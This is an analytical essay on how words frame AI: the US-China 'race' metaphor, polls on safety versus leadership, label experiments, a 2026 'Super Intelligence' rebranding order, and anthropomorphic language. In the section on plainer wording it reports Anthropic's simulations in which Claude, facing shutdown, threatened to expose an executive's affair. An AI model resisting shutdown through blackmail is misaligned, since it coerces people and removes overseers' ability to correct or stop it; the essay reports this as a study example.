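If talk of a race creates the race, Chinese policy should have shifted toward pooling computing power or putting large sums of state money into AGI after American officials began to talk more about a race. If the word "race" only describes events, American talk of a race should follow Chinese advances, and Chinese policy should stay much the same regardless of that talk.

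The metaphor's defenders have the better evidence on timing. The fears of 2017 followed a Chinese plan, and politicians declared a "Sputnik moment" within days of DeepSeek's success in January 2025. But China's AI+ framework came out shortly after the US Action Plan and still left out AGI. This suggests China is not running the race the defenders describe. It is also evidence against the critics' warning of a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the Action Plan was the most forceful official statement of the metaphor and had not drawn China in.

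The critics also say that the metaphor prevents cooperation, but recent events only partly support this. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. In November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that competition would not affect this. So rivals who talk of winning can still cooperate on narrow matters. Broader rules remain contentious. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the same November meeting that regulation could hamper innovation. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai complained that the Action Plan's first line made things hard for people in China who were arguing for safety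 guardrails.

Two tests could help show whether the word "race" itself weakens AI regulation. One would be to compare AI with industries that have no Chinese rival. If companies in those industries fend off rules just as successfully, the metaphor adds little to AI companies' lobbying. A more direct test would be to give officials intelligence reports that are identical except for using either "race" or "competition", and ask which rules they would support.

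### Three messages about an arms race

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran a test of this general kind on the American public and published it in 2019, in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. All participants first read that leading analysts believed "an AI arms race is beginning" between the United States and China. A control group read nothing more. Each of the others read one of three short news articles:

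- The nationalist article argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior official of the National Security Council.
- The article on risks warned that the arms race could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The article on common humanity gave the same warning and quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

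Participants then rated two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the AI arms race". The second was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, "even if doing so requires giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages".

On average, people weakly agreed with both statements. The articles barely changed their answers, except that the article on risks lowered agreement with more military investment by 27 per cent. GovAI does not explain in the text what this is a percentage of, so the effect is hard to compare with those in other experiments. It may also be partly due to chance. Three articles and two statements make six comparisons, and six independent tests would produce at least one statistically significant result about a quarter of the time even if no article had any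 effect. The article with Hawking's words included the same warning of war but made no clear difference.

Many participants saw no conflict between cooperation and more military investment. Their answers to the two statements were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), and 29 per cent of those who favoured cooperation also favoured more military investment. Readers of the article on risks were more likely to treat the policies as alternatives. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that future messages should explain how military investment makes cooperation less likely.

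### Polls on safety and China

Later polls asked about American leadership in AI and about safety rules. RAND, an American research organisation, initiated its own survey and paid for it with operating income and philanthropic gifts. Some of the results appear in *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (RAND, 2025) and others in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026). The polling company Change Research ran its own survey, described in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026), and named no outside sponsor. A third poll, reported in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026), came from the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members include people whose jobs AI threatens.

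| Sponsor and sample | Wording | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2,000 adults, March and April 2025 | How important is it that "the United States be the world leader in AI development and use"? | 72% chose 6 or more out of 10 |
| RAND, same survey | How worried would people feel "if China was the world leader in AI development and use"? | 72% chose 6 or more |
| RAND, same survey | How important is it that the most capable systems "be monitored for safety and overseen by a responsible entity"? | 78% chose 6 or more |
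| Change Research, 2,702 registered voters, April 2026 | Stricter rules, "even if it means potentially ceding the lead in AI to China" | A majority preferred stricter rules |
| Human Artistry Campaign, Americans, published March 2026 | AI guardrails, and the belief that it is "important that America leads China in technology" | Guardrails were more popular |

The wording in the last two rows is a paraphrase by Swartz and Jones, and the exact questions could matter a good deal.

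RAND concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's view of a race that America must win. But its questions did not mention a race, and people can want their country to lead without believing that it is in one. The questions also did not ask people to weigh leading against anything else. Change Research did ask, and most voters chose rules over leading, although the word "potentially" in the question makes losing the lead sound avoidable. In an earlier Change Research survey, from March 2025, a majority wanted America to keep its lead and to slow China's progress. The Human Artistry Campaign's result is weaker evidence about priorities, because it compares the popularity of two items that respondents did not have to choose between.

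RAND also asked whom people would trust to manage and operate advanced AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose an arrangement, more than half picked a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business. This suggests that many Americans who see AI partly as a contest with China would still accept international oversight.

### Why the public seems unmoved

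Officials constantly repeat the race metaphor, but it seems to have little influence on what voters want. The design of the 2019 experiment partly explains this. Everyone in it, including the control group, read about an "AI arms race", so Zhang and Dafoe tested the effect of adding further messages to the metaphor, not the effect of the metaphor itself. Many participants in later polls had probably already heard of the race, a problem known as pretreatment. A small effect would also be unsurprising, because Brugman and colleagues found an average *d* of 0.04 for metaphorical words.

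Voters may also accept the metaphor without accepting its last implication. Someone who wants America to win can still want safety tests, just as a motor racing fan can want crash barriers. The word "race" makes slowing down look like a disadvantage, but it doesn't determine how large that disadvantage is or which other goals would justify it.

Officials have other reasons to use the word "race". Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." If she is right, the metaphor helps officials and companies win support for plans they already have, possibly without changing anyone's beliefs about AI. Its effect would then appear more in budgets and congressional votes than in public surveys. Schiff and Schiff's experiment gives this idea little support, since state legislators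 engaged with ethics as much as with competition. But a legislator who votes for a safety rule, unlike one who clicks on a link, may have to answer an opponent who calls the rule a gift to China.

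## What a technology's name does to opinion

Claim 4 is that a technology's name alone can make people think better or worse of it. Critics of the race metaphor can avoid the word "race", but they can hardly discuss AI without naming it.

### How a name could change an opinion

"Living fertiliser" and "engineered soil bacteria" refer to the same organisms but have different connotations. If people approve of one more than the other, there are three likely explanations.

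One way a name can affect opinion is through association. "Engineered" may bring to mind a laboratory, and someone who dislikes laboratories may then like the product less, although they have learned nothing new about it.

A name also places a thing in a category, and people expect it to resemble the other things there. Fertiliser usually comes in a bag and wears off within a season or two, so a farmer may assume that "living fertiliser" wears off too. That would be a serious mistake, because nobody can remove these bacteria from the soil. Officials also sort by category, and they may require different tests for a fertiliser than for an engineered organism.

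People may also picture different things when they hear the same name. Suppose half of those polled take "living fertiliser" to mean compost, and 90 per cent of them approve. The other half correctly picture engineered bacteria, and 30 per cent of them approve. Overall approval will be 60 per cent. A clearer name would cut that to 30 per cent without changing anyone's opinion of compost or of the bacteria.

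Researchers can partly separate these explanations by asking which words a name brings to mind, asking what people expect of the product, or giving everyone the same definition. A shared definition should remove an effect that arises because people picture different things when they hear the name, but it may do little to reduce one that comes from an unpleasant association.

### "Global warming" and "climate change"

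The best-known experiment on labels is about climate. In *"Global warming" or "climate change"?* (2011), Jonathon Schuldt, Sara Konrath and Norbert Schwarz asked 2,267 Americans whether the phenomenon was really happening, and randomly assigned each person to read one of the two names.

| Share who said it was happening | "Global warming" | "Climate change" | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
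| Everyone | 67.7% | 74.0% | 6.3 |
| Republicans | 44.0% | 60.2% | 16.2 |
| Democrats | 86.9% | 86.4% | −0.5 |

The gap between the parties was 43 points when the question said "global warming" and 26 when it said "climate change". The wording's effect on Republicans was about 0.33 (Cohen's *h*), roughly half the size of the disease problem's effect in large replications. Schuldt and colleagues suggest that a cold winter seems to count against "global warming", while "climate change" fits unusual weather of any kind.

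That explanation is partly about what the names refer to, because they don't mean quite the same thing. The questions also used different verbs, with the world's temperature "going up" in one and "changing" in the other. A temperature can change by going down as well as up, so more people should accept the "changing" statement whichever name comes with it. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the name.

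In a 2002 memo, the Republican consultant Frank Luntz recommended "climate change" over "global warming" because it sounded less frightening. Ana Villar and Jon Krosnick tested this in *Global warming vs. climate change, taxes vs. prices* (2011) by asking Americans how serious the problem was. The two names produced equal ratings overall. Republicans rated "climate change" as more serious, the opposite of what Luntz predicted, while Democrats rated "global warming" as more serious. A similar experiment in 31 European countries found no difference.

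*Does the label really matter?* (Schuldt, Enns and Cavaliere, 2017) found that Americans still doubted "global warming" more than "climate change". But there is little evidence that the name changes what people are willing to do. *Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action* (Goldwert, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested ten terms, including "climate crisis" and "global heating", on 6,132 people in 63 countries and found no effect on willingness to act. With about 600 people per term, the study could probably have detected a difference of about *d* = 0.16 between any two terms.

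Pretreatment may be part of the reason, since most people had heard these terms for years before they took part in any study. Labels may affect opinion more when the technology is newer.

### Meat without animals, and software with three names

Companies can now grow meat from animal cells without slaughtering an animal, and have argued for years about what to call it. In *What's in a name?*, Christopher Bryant and Julie Barnett (2019) presented it to 185 people as "clean meat", "cultured meat", "animal free meat" or "lab grown meat". People had more positive attitudes to "clean meat" than to "lab grown meat", and were more willing to try or buy the product when it was called "clean" or "animal free" than when it was called "lab grown".

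The participants also listed words that came to mind. People who saw a more attractive name listed more pleasant words, and this statistically accounted for much of the difference in attitudes. This suggests that the names influenced attitudes through association, but doesn't prove it, because someone who already likes an idea will probably also list pleasant words for it. "Animal free" also states a fact about the product, so part of its advantage may come from emphasizing that fact.

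With about 46 people per name, the study could reliably detect only differences of around 0.6 or more. Small studies that find an effect tend to overestimate it, so this one is better evidence that the name matters than of how much it matters. Shoppers also see things the participants didn't, such as the price and packaging.

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"*, varied the term used for systems that make or support decisions in two studies, with 397 and 622 people. The term changed how people perceived a system, such as how complex it seemed, and how they evaluated it, such as how much they trusted it.

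It can be rational to respond differently to "AI" and "a computer program." Every AI system is a computer program, but most computer programs are not AI, so when a description doesn't explain how a system works, the label is the reader's best clue. A person who reads that "a computer program" will choose between job applicants may picture a simple checklist, while one who reads "AI" may picture something that learned from thousands of past decisions.

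Langer and colleagues warn other researchers that if one team measures trust in "algorithms" and another measures trust in "AI", their results may conflict only because they used different words.

### What 500 people took "AI" to mean

Polls about AI have the same problem, since most of them name the technology without describing it. Two American polls from 2025 asked different questions, so both could be right even though their results seem to conflict. Ipsos found that 42 per cent of people saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI, while 41 per cent disagreed. Pew found that 50 per cent were concerned about AI and only 10 per cent were excited.

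Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* investigated what people had in mind when they gave such answers. On 30 October 2025, Second Raven presented 500 American adults with the Ipsos statement "Products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks." An AI interviewer then asked them what they had pictured. Most had thought of tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini. Others had thought of voice assistants, search engines, fitness trackers or medical devices, and some had pictured something futuristic that they had never used.

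The interviews also revealed what people had taken into account.

| What people considered | Share of sample | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only effects on individuals, such as saving time | 64% | 62% | 10% |
| At least some effects on society, such as lost jobs | 36% | 31% | 39% |
| Everyone | 100% | 50% | 20% |

Second Raven concludes that the answers were "determined entirely" by what people were thinking about when they read "AI". The interviews don't establish that, because nobody assigned people to think about society, and a person who already distrusts AI has more reason to bring up lost jobs when explaining an answer.

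The table is also more about the considerations that come to mind than about what people take "AI" to refer to. Two people can both picture ChatGPT, and one may think of homework while the other thinks of unemployment. This fits the weighting model, since they differ in the considerations they bring to the same meaning of "AI". A test of whether the label's reference affects opinion would need to compare how favourable people were when they pictured chatbots and when they pictured medical devices, and Second Raven gives no figures for this.

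Second Raven predicts that approval will fall as more people consider society. If the share who do so rose from 36 to 60 per cent, and the newcomers answered like those already in the group, agreement would fall from about 51 per cent to 43. But people who turn to social questions later may be more optimistic about them.

Survey researchers can reduce the confusion by defining their terms. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,514 Swiss adults in early 2022 and another 1,488 in summer 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. They told all respondents that AI was computer software that learns from data and can then make decisions or predictions, and gave examples such as Siri and self-driving cars.

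Opinion of AI changed between the two surveys even though the name and definition stayed the same. The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23 to 30 per cent, and support for leaving decisions to humans alone rose from 18 to 26 per cent. Acceptance fell significantly in four of the seven situations the survey described. ChatGPT is the obvious explanation, but two surveys aren't enough to rule out other events in the 17 months between them, and some people may have pictured a chatbot in 2023 despite the definition. Whatever the cause, a label's connotations can change considerably without any change in its official meaning.

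### Where "artificial intelligence" came from

The computer scientist John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, in a grant proposal written with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon. They wanted money for a two-month summer project at Dartmouth College in 1956. The proposed topics included programming languages, neural networks and machines that improve themselves.

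Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, says that "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from the start. In this account, the proposal that introduced the term needed a single name that would cover diverse problems, appeal to funders, and set the project apart from cybernetics, the neighbouring field that Norbert Wiener led. McCarthy later confirmed that he had wanted to escape that association.

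The name "artificial intelligence" has gone in and out of fashion. Early researchers promised too much, and American and British funders cut their support after critical reports in 1966 and 1973. During these "AI winters", researchers kept doing much the same work on translation, speech and image recognition, but often avoided calling it AI because the label had become a liability. Researchers in many of these fields now call their work AI again.

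Bender's main objection is that the term doesn't refer to a coherent set of technologies and never has. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People apply "AI" to systems that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, translate, transcribe speech, recommend films, match faces and generate text.
2. These are separate systems, each built for its own purpose, even if some share components.
3. A single name suggests a single thing that does all of this, which would be impressively flexible.
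4. Definitions that appeal to human intelligence don't help, because that concept is itself unclear and the list of things only people can do keeps changing.
5. So anyone who discusses "AI" without a working definition risks talking nonsense.

We can learn little about what a name refers to from its origin. The biochemist Casimir Funk coined "vitamine" in 1912 because he took the substances to be amines, a class of nitrogen compounds. Most are not amines, and they have little in common chemically. The word is still useful because it groups the substances by what they do for the body. "AI" might similarly group machines by what they do, even if they work differently inside.

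Step 2 is also weaker than it used to be. A program that predicts protein shapes is still a specialised system, but one large language model can now translate, write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about a photograph, as anyone with a chatbot can check. Bender objects that researchers have wrongly treated collections of test tasks as proof of general ability. But a system counts against step 2 if it can do several of the listed jobs, even if it lacks human-like generality.

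Step 4 is harder to answer. American law defines AI without comparing it to people, as a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives that humans have set. That definition is clear enough to use, but so broad that it covers film recommenders and might cover smart thermostats. Bender's practical advice to write "facial recognition" when that is what one means is still sound, even if the term "AI" is more coherent than the argument claims.

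### The "Super Intelligence" order

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The order applies to letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents.

Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep the term "artificial intelligence", according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The order defines the new term by using the definition of "artificial intelligence" already in American law. Trump used the same definition in his January 2025 order commissioning the AI Action Plan, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. The new order therefore changes the term's connotation but not what it refers to, much as an experimenter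 would, though without a comparison group.

The order's stated reason is that today's systems "far exceed what was envisioned" when the old term came into use and do more than imitate human intelligence. Trump's own reason was that "artificial", which he called "a fake word", makes the technology sound like a hoax.

Trump's complaint has some merit, because "artificial" can mean either made by people, as in artificial light, or imitation, as in artificial flowers. McCarthy's proposal was about machines with real abilities, but a listener can easily hear the second sense. The official reason is less convincing, because "super" may suit the most capable models, but the order also applies it to every modest program that the legal definition covers.

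A third motive was probably to reduce public opposition. Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, reports that leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley feared a backlash against AI and data centres, and describes the name as part of an effort to "shift the narrative". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had begun to call data centres "super intelligence factories".

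There was little public consultation on the name. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a vote in which Trump's followers on his social network, Truth Social, chose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". Of more than 50,000 votes, 65 per cent went to "super intelligence". When the polling company YouGov asked the public, 53 per cent thought "artificial intelligence" was the better term and 9 per cent preferred "super intelligence".

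### A name that was already taken

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses the word for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field, and researchers still use it in roughly that way. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, accordingly describes Trump's choice as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. The order writes the term as two capitalized words, but it sounds the same when spoken.

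People use the older term, "superintelligence", when they warn that humanity could lose control. On 23 September, six days before the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports. They meant one especially powerful type of AI, but under the order's definition their proposal would outlaw film recommendations. A voter who hears a ten-second news item might confuse the two meanings, though a court would be unlikely to, because a bill can define its own terms.

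All three explanations of label effects apply here, but they don't all imply the same effect on opinion. Because of its associations, "super" may sound splendid to one person and menacing to another. Trump himself said in December that the technology "might be too super" at times. The name also groups ordinary software with machines that outthink everybody. And a researcher and a farmer who both read "Super Intelligence" on a government website may picture very different things.

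The order also started work on a new definition, which could change what the term refers to. It gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose wording for Congress, including possible changes to the legal definition of AI. No draft seems to have become public by early December, although Kratsios may have delivered one privately. A narrower definition would matter far more than a new name on a website, because it could leave some systems outside rules that now apply to them.

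### Who adopted the name

California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an order under which state agencies will keep using the term "artificial intelligence", whatever the federal government calls it. Wiley warns of complications if federal terms diverge from those in state laws, international standards and companies' own compliance rules. A company that does business with both the federal and California governments may now need to use different terms for the same product.

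Federal agencies have mostly complied with the rebrand, but not consistently, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). A State Department page on Pax Silica, a programme to secure the supply chain for AI, calls it the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced awards for "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects on its list have "AI" in their names, including AXIS, which is short for "AI-extended Interfacial Separations".

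Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", but several executives kept saying "AI" at the event. Huang corrected himself after one slip and promised to "get good at this". Some company representatives told Lawler that they would use "SI" with the president and the federal government, and others did not expect the term to spread any further.

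Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that members of Congress would reserve "SI" for models at or near superintelligence in the older sense. Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy". The choice of name has thus become a sign of political loyalty. This is the information leakage that Sher and McKenzie described, except that here listeners can infer the speaker's politics.

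### Would the new name change opinions?

Nobody seems to have published a randomised test of whether calling the technology "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" changes people's opinion of it. The YouGov poll measured which name people preferred, but that doesn't show whether either name affects what they think of the technology.

Earlier experiments suggest that an effect is possible but don't show how large it would be. The names for cell-grown meat affected opinions of a product that hardly anyone had tried. AI in late 2026 is more like climate change, because most people have heard about it for years and have views that don't depend on the name. Lawler expects AI to seem just as frightening under any other name. The Swiss surveys give some support to that, since opinion there changed with events while the label stayed the same.

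A new name may also lose whatever advantage it starts with. The psychologist Steven Pinker calls this the "euphemism treadmill". People replace a word that has picked up bad associations, but the new word picks them up too because the thing itself hasn't changed. If a data centre raises its neighbours' electricity bills, calling it a "super intelligence factory" won't improve their opinion of it for long.

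A good test would randomly assign people to one of the two names and give half of each group the legal definition. If the names produced different opinions only among people without the definition, the names probably led them to picture different systems. If the difference remained among people with the definition, the names' associations would be a more likely cause. Researchers would need about 6,300 people to detect a *d* of 0.1 both with and without the definition. They would also have to separate reactions to the word from reactions to Trump, perhaps by running the same test in a country where few people have heard of the order.

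## Describing AI systems as if they had minds

A program runs the same way whatever names programmers give its parts. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) criticized AI researchers for using names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL, which he called "wishful mnemonics". A researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program still has to demonstrate, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott suggested that researchers rename the loop G0034 and see whether they can convince anyone that G0034 implements part of understanding.

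In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) found the same habit in the names of tests, such as the General Language Understanding Evaluation. When programs outscored people on such tests, news outlets ran headlines saying that computers were getting better than humans at reading. But the tests covered only narrow versions of the skills in their names, and programs could often score well by exploiting statistical shortcuts. Although AI systems have improved enormously since then, those scores were poor evidence of understanding.

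Such names are one kind of anthropomorphic language, which attributes human capacities, such as thinking or wanting, to something that is not human. People now use it constantly about AI, in verbs as well as names. They say that a model "knows" the answer, "decides" to search the web or "hallucinates" a source.

### The case against mental words

The case against this language has three premises:

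1. Words such as "understands" and "decides" imply that a system has human capacities that it lacks, or that nobody has shown it to have.
2. Readers accept the implication, so they see the system differently than they would after a plainer description.
3. This changes how much they trust the system, whom they blame when it does harm, or which policies they want.

In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), Bender and Inie argue that describing AI systems as if they had minds oversells the systems, encourages people to rely on them too much, and keeps developers from being held accountable for what their products do. A companion piece, *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (2026), sorts this language into categories and proposes substitutes.

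| Category | Common wording | Proposed substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Cognition | "hallucination" | "undesirable output" |
| Cognition | "goal" | "success condition" |
| Emotion | ChatGPT "struggles" with a task | None, because computers have no emotional states to describe |
| Communication | "prompt" and "answer" | "text input" and "output" |
| Agency | "ChatGPT assisted students" | "the students used ChatGPT" |
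| Agency | "AI agent" | "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator" |
| Human roles | "tutor", "co-creator" | Words for a tool and what it does |
| Names | "Claude" | "Anthropic's conversation simulator" |

Words that attribute agency to AI systems matter most for blame. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* argues that responsibility looks less clear when people say a system "decided" something than when they say a company configured, tested and released a model with known limitations. Baria and Cross (2021), in *The brain is a computer is a brain*, describe a case at Stanford's medical centre in which administrators got access to COVID-19 vaccines before front-line staff. The administrators blamed an "algorithm", and protesting staff gathered in the lobby and swore at it, but it turned out to be a fairly simple formula that a few people had designed.

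This example supports the worry about blame better than the worry about mental words, because "algorithm" is a technical term that doesn't imply a mind. Officials can evidently shift blame onto an algorithm without describing it as if it had one. The staff also protested in their employer's lobby, so they probably had some idea of who was responsible.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes a study of trust by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming. People who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge, memory and reasoning were more likely to take its advice, while those who credited it with feelings were slightly less likely to. So if mental words increase trust, "knows" and "reasons" are more likely to do so than "feels". But the study didn't vary the wording, and people may have rated ChatGPT as intelligent because its advice had helped them.

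### "Hallucination" and its rivals

When a chatbot invents a court case, people say it hallucinated. To hallucinate ordinarily means to perceive something that isn't there, but a chatbot that makes up a case has not misperceived a real one. The researchers Mills and Angell object that the word suggests a system that had a grip on reality and briefly lost it.

The word may also mislead people about the cause of false statements. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, and *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) traces them to this ordinary process. Bender and Inie go further and say that desirable and undesirable outputs differ fundamentally only to the people who interpret them, not within the system.

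Researchers have suggested several replacements for "hallucination". Mills and Angell prefer "AI mirage", which puts the illusion in the user instead of the machine. The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater chose "bullshit", meaning talk produced without concern for whether it is true. Others favour "confabulation", the psychiatric term for filling gaps in memory with false details without intending to deceive. According to *Confabulation* (2024), this term doesn't imply that the model has sensory experiences, and it is less likely to offend people who have hallucinations. But it still compares the model to a human patient. Researchers also haven't settled what they want to replace, since *AI Hallucinations* (2024) found no consistent definition of "hallucination".

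The term "undesirable output" avoids the analogy but is vague. An insult, a recipe for poison and a wrong date are all undesirable, and a developer would deal with each differently.

The term also merges two kinds of false answer that *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates. In that paper, a confabulation is a false answer that the model keeps giving no matter what anyone changes at the time of asking, probably because it never stored the fact or cannot retrieve it. In a semantic illusion, the model has the fact but still answers wrongly. The name comes from a human error. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people say "two", even though they know it was Noah's ark.

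If this distinction holds up, a better question might prevent a semantic illusion, while a confabulation would call for more training or a way to look the fact up. The distinction is also hard to reconcile with Bender and Inie's claim, because the two kinds of error differ in what the model has stored, not just in how readers judge the result.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of mental words for machines. To take the "intentional stance" towards something is to treat it as a rational agent and predict its behaviour in four steps:

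1. Assume that it acts rationally.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation.
3. Work out what it ought to want, given its purpose.
4. Predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants if those beliefs are true.

Dennett's example is a chess program whose queen you have just attacked with your bishop. You would run out of time if you tried to predict its reply from the voltages in the chip or from thousands of lines of code. If you say instead that the program "believes" the bishop is a threat and "wants" to keep its queen, you can predict in a second that it will probably move or defend the queen. Dennett justifies these words on the grounds that they help us predict what the program will do, and using them doesn't commit anyone to a view about whether the program has experiences.

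A mental term is misleading if it implies wrong predictions about an AI system's behavior. Saying that a chatbot "knows" the capital of Australia implies that it will answer correctly in French, in a crossword clue and in a question about embassies. If it answers correctly for only one phrasing, "knows" is the wrong word. "Hallucinates" is less apt still, because it suggests passing episodes in an otherwise reliable observer. Someone who expects such episodes will watch for strange answers, but false answers often look normal.

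Mental words can also describe what happens inside a system. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites an experiment by Li and colleagues, who trained a small language model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered that representation, the model's moves changed. So "It keeps track of the board" would pass McDermott's test even if the program were called G0034. Keeping track of a board is much less than understanding in the full human sense, so the first premise needs to be checked separately for each capacity.

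Critics accept that mental words are often harmless. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) gives the example of someone who says the computer "hates" them when it won't connect to a projector. Nobody takes this literally. But a language model replies in fluent sentences, so people are much more tempted to take mental words about it literally. Mitchell adds that shorthand can mislead the public and the journalists who report on AI, and can unconsciously shape how experts see their own systems. Dennett's defence doesn't answer this worry, because a word can help an engineer predict a system and still give a newspaper reader the wrong idea. Experiments can test whether readers are misled in this way.

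### What plainer wording leaves out

A description without mental words also leaves things out, so it is still a frame. Bender and Inie recommend "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator" partly because it has a "suitably gross acronym". Their term encourages readers to be wary as much as "intelligent assistant" encourages them to relax.

The rule of attributing actions to people can also hide what a system did. In the case of the letting agency whose AI system sent a locksmith to the wrong flat, "The agency used software to change the locks" is useful to a lawyer because it identifies who can pay the family. But it is a poor description for an engineer, because nobody at the agency chose that flat or knew about the locksmith. An engineer could find the fault more easily from "The system misread a message and ordered a locksmith."

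The choice of description matters more as AI systems do more without instructions for each step. In 2025, Anthropic described simulations in which its model Claude learned that an executive planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal his affair to his wife and superiors. "Researchers used Claude to write a threat" would suggest that they had asked for one. "Claude's output included a threat" is accurate but omits the connection with the shutdown, which someone would need to know to predict when it might happen again. A description from the intentional stance includes that connection: the model acted as if it wanted to keep running. The "as if" is needed because the behaviour alone doesn't show that Claude wanted anything in the way a person does.

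### Do readers take the words literally?

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the second premise directly. They collected published articles about language models and about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products. They edited seven to eight pages on each topic into two versions with the same content.

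The editors changed whether a verb is typical of humans and whether the AI system or a person performs the action. One version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". "Smart engines" that make predictions became "complex sets of algorithms" that companies use to make predictions.

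The analysis covered 815 people in the United States, after the researchers excluded those who did badly on a comprehension test. Each person answered questions about AI before and after reading one set of articles. The questions covered five topics: responsibility for harm, loss of human control, replacement of human workers, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society. For 97 people, the set consisted of unedited articles about the dangers of AI, including Anthropic's account of the blackmail simulations. This group's answers showed whether a single session could change anyone's mind.

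The effect of the wording is the change among readers of one version minus the change among readers of the other. The table gives the average effect across the two technologies, calculated from the published group means. The first three outcomes are on five-point scales. For the last, people ranked the user, the developer and the AI system from 1 (most responsible) to 3.

| Outcome | Change after human-like wording | Change after plain wording | Bayes factor for no effect of wording | Change after articles on dangers |
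|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society is positive | +0.12 | +0.09 | 8.2 | −0.40 |
| Safety testing works | +0.17 | +0.20 | 8.0 | −0.32 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.52 | −0.55 | 7.1 | −0.14 |
| Rank of the AI system for responsibility | +0.01 | +0.02 | 7.3 | −0.07 |

Higher values of these Bayes factors favor "no effect", and values above 3 are evidence that the wording made no difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, 12 of the 13 outcomes had Bayes factors above 3. The exception, whether AI will become as good as human teachers, was inconclusive at 1.8.

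The two clear results for the articles on dangers were that readers came to see AI's effect on society as less positive and had less confidence in safety testing. The questions on testing were different before and after the reading, which could by itself have changed the answers. But confidence rose in the other four groups, which answered the same questions.

The figures for loss of control are misleading for a similar reason. Agreement fell in every group because the later statements were more extreme, such as that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. All five groups started at about 3.2. Agreement fell least among readers of the articles on dangers, to 3.07, and dropped to between 2.44 and 2.88 in the other groups. Hou and colleagues found a simple before-and-after comparison inconclusive, but that comparison misses this difference between groups.

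### How strong is the null result?

A Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the researchers expected if there was one. The larger the expected effect, the more easily a difference near zero counts as evidence for no effect. Hou and colleagues assumed that possible effects followed a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of an eighth of the scale, or 0.5 points on a five-point scale. That is a lot to expect from a change of wording, given that the articles on dangers shifted opinion of AI's social effect by only 0.40.

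Hou and colleagues repeated their analysis with the expected effect halved. When the two technologies were analysed separately, the number of results favouring no effect fell from 17 to 5 out of 26, and none switched to favouring an effect. The combined results draw on more people, so most would probably still exceed the threshold of 3, though by a smaller margin.

For AI's effect on society, the difference between the two wordings was about 0.03 points, and the published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.1. An effect half as large as that of the articles on dangers is therefore very unlikely, but a true effect of 0.05 would fit the data well.

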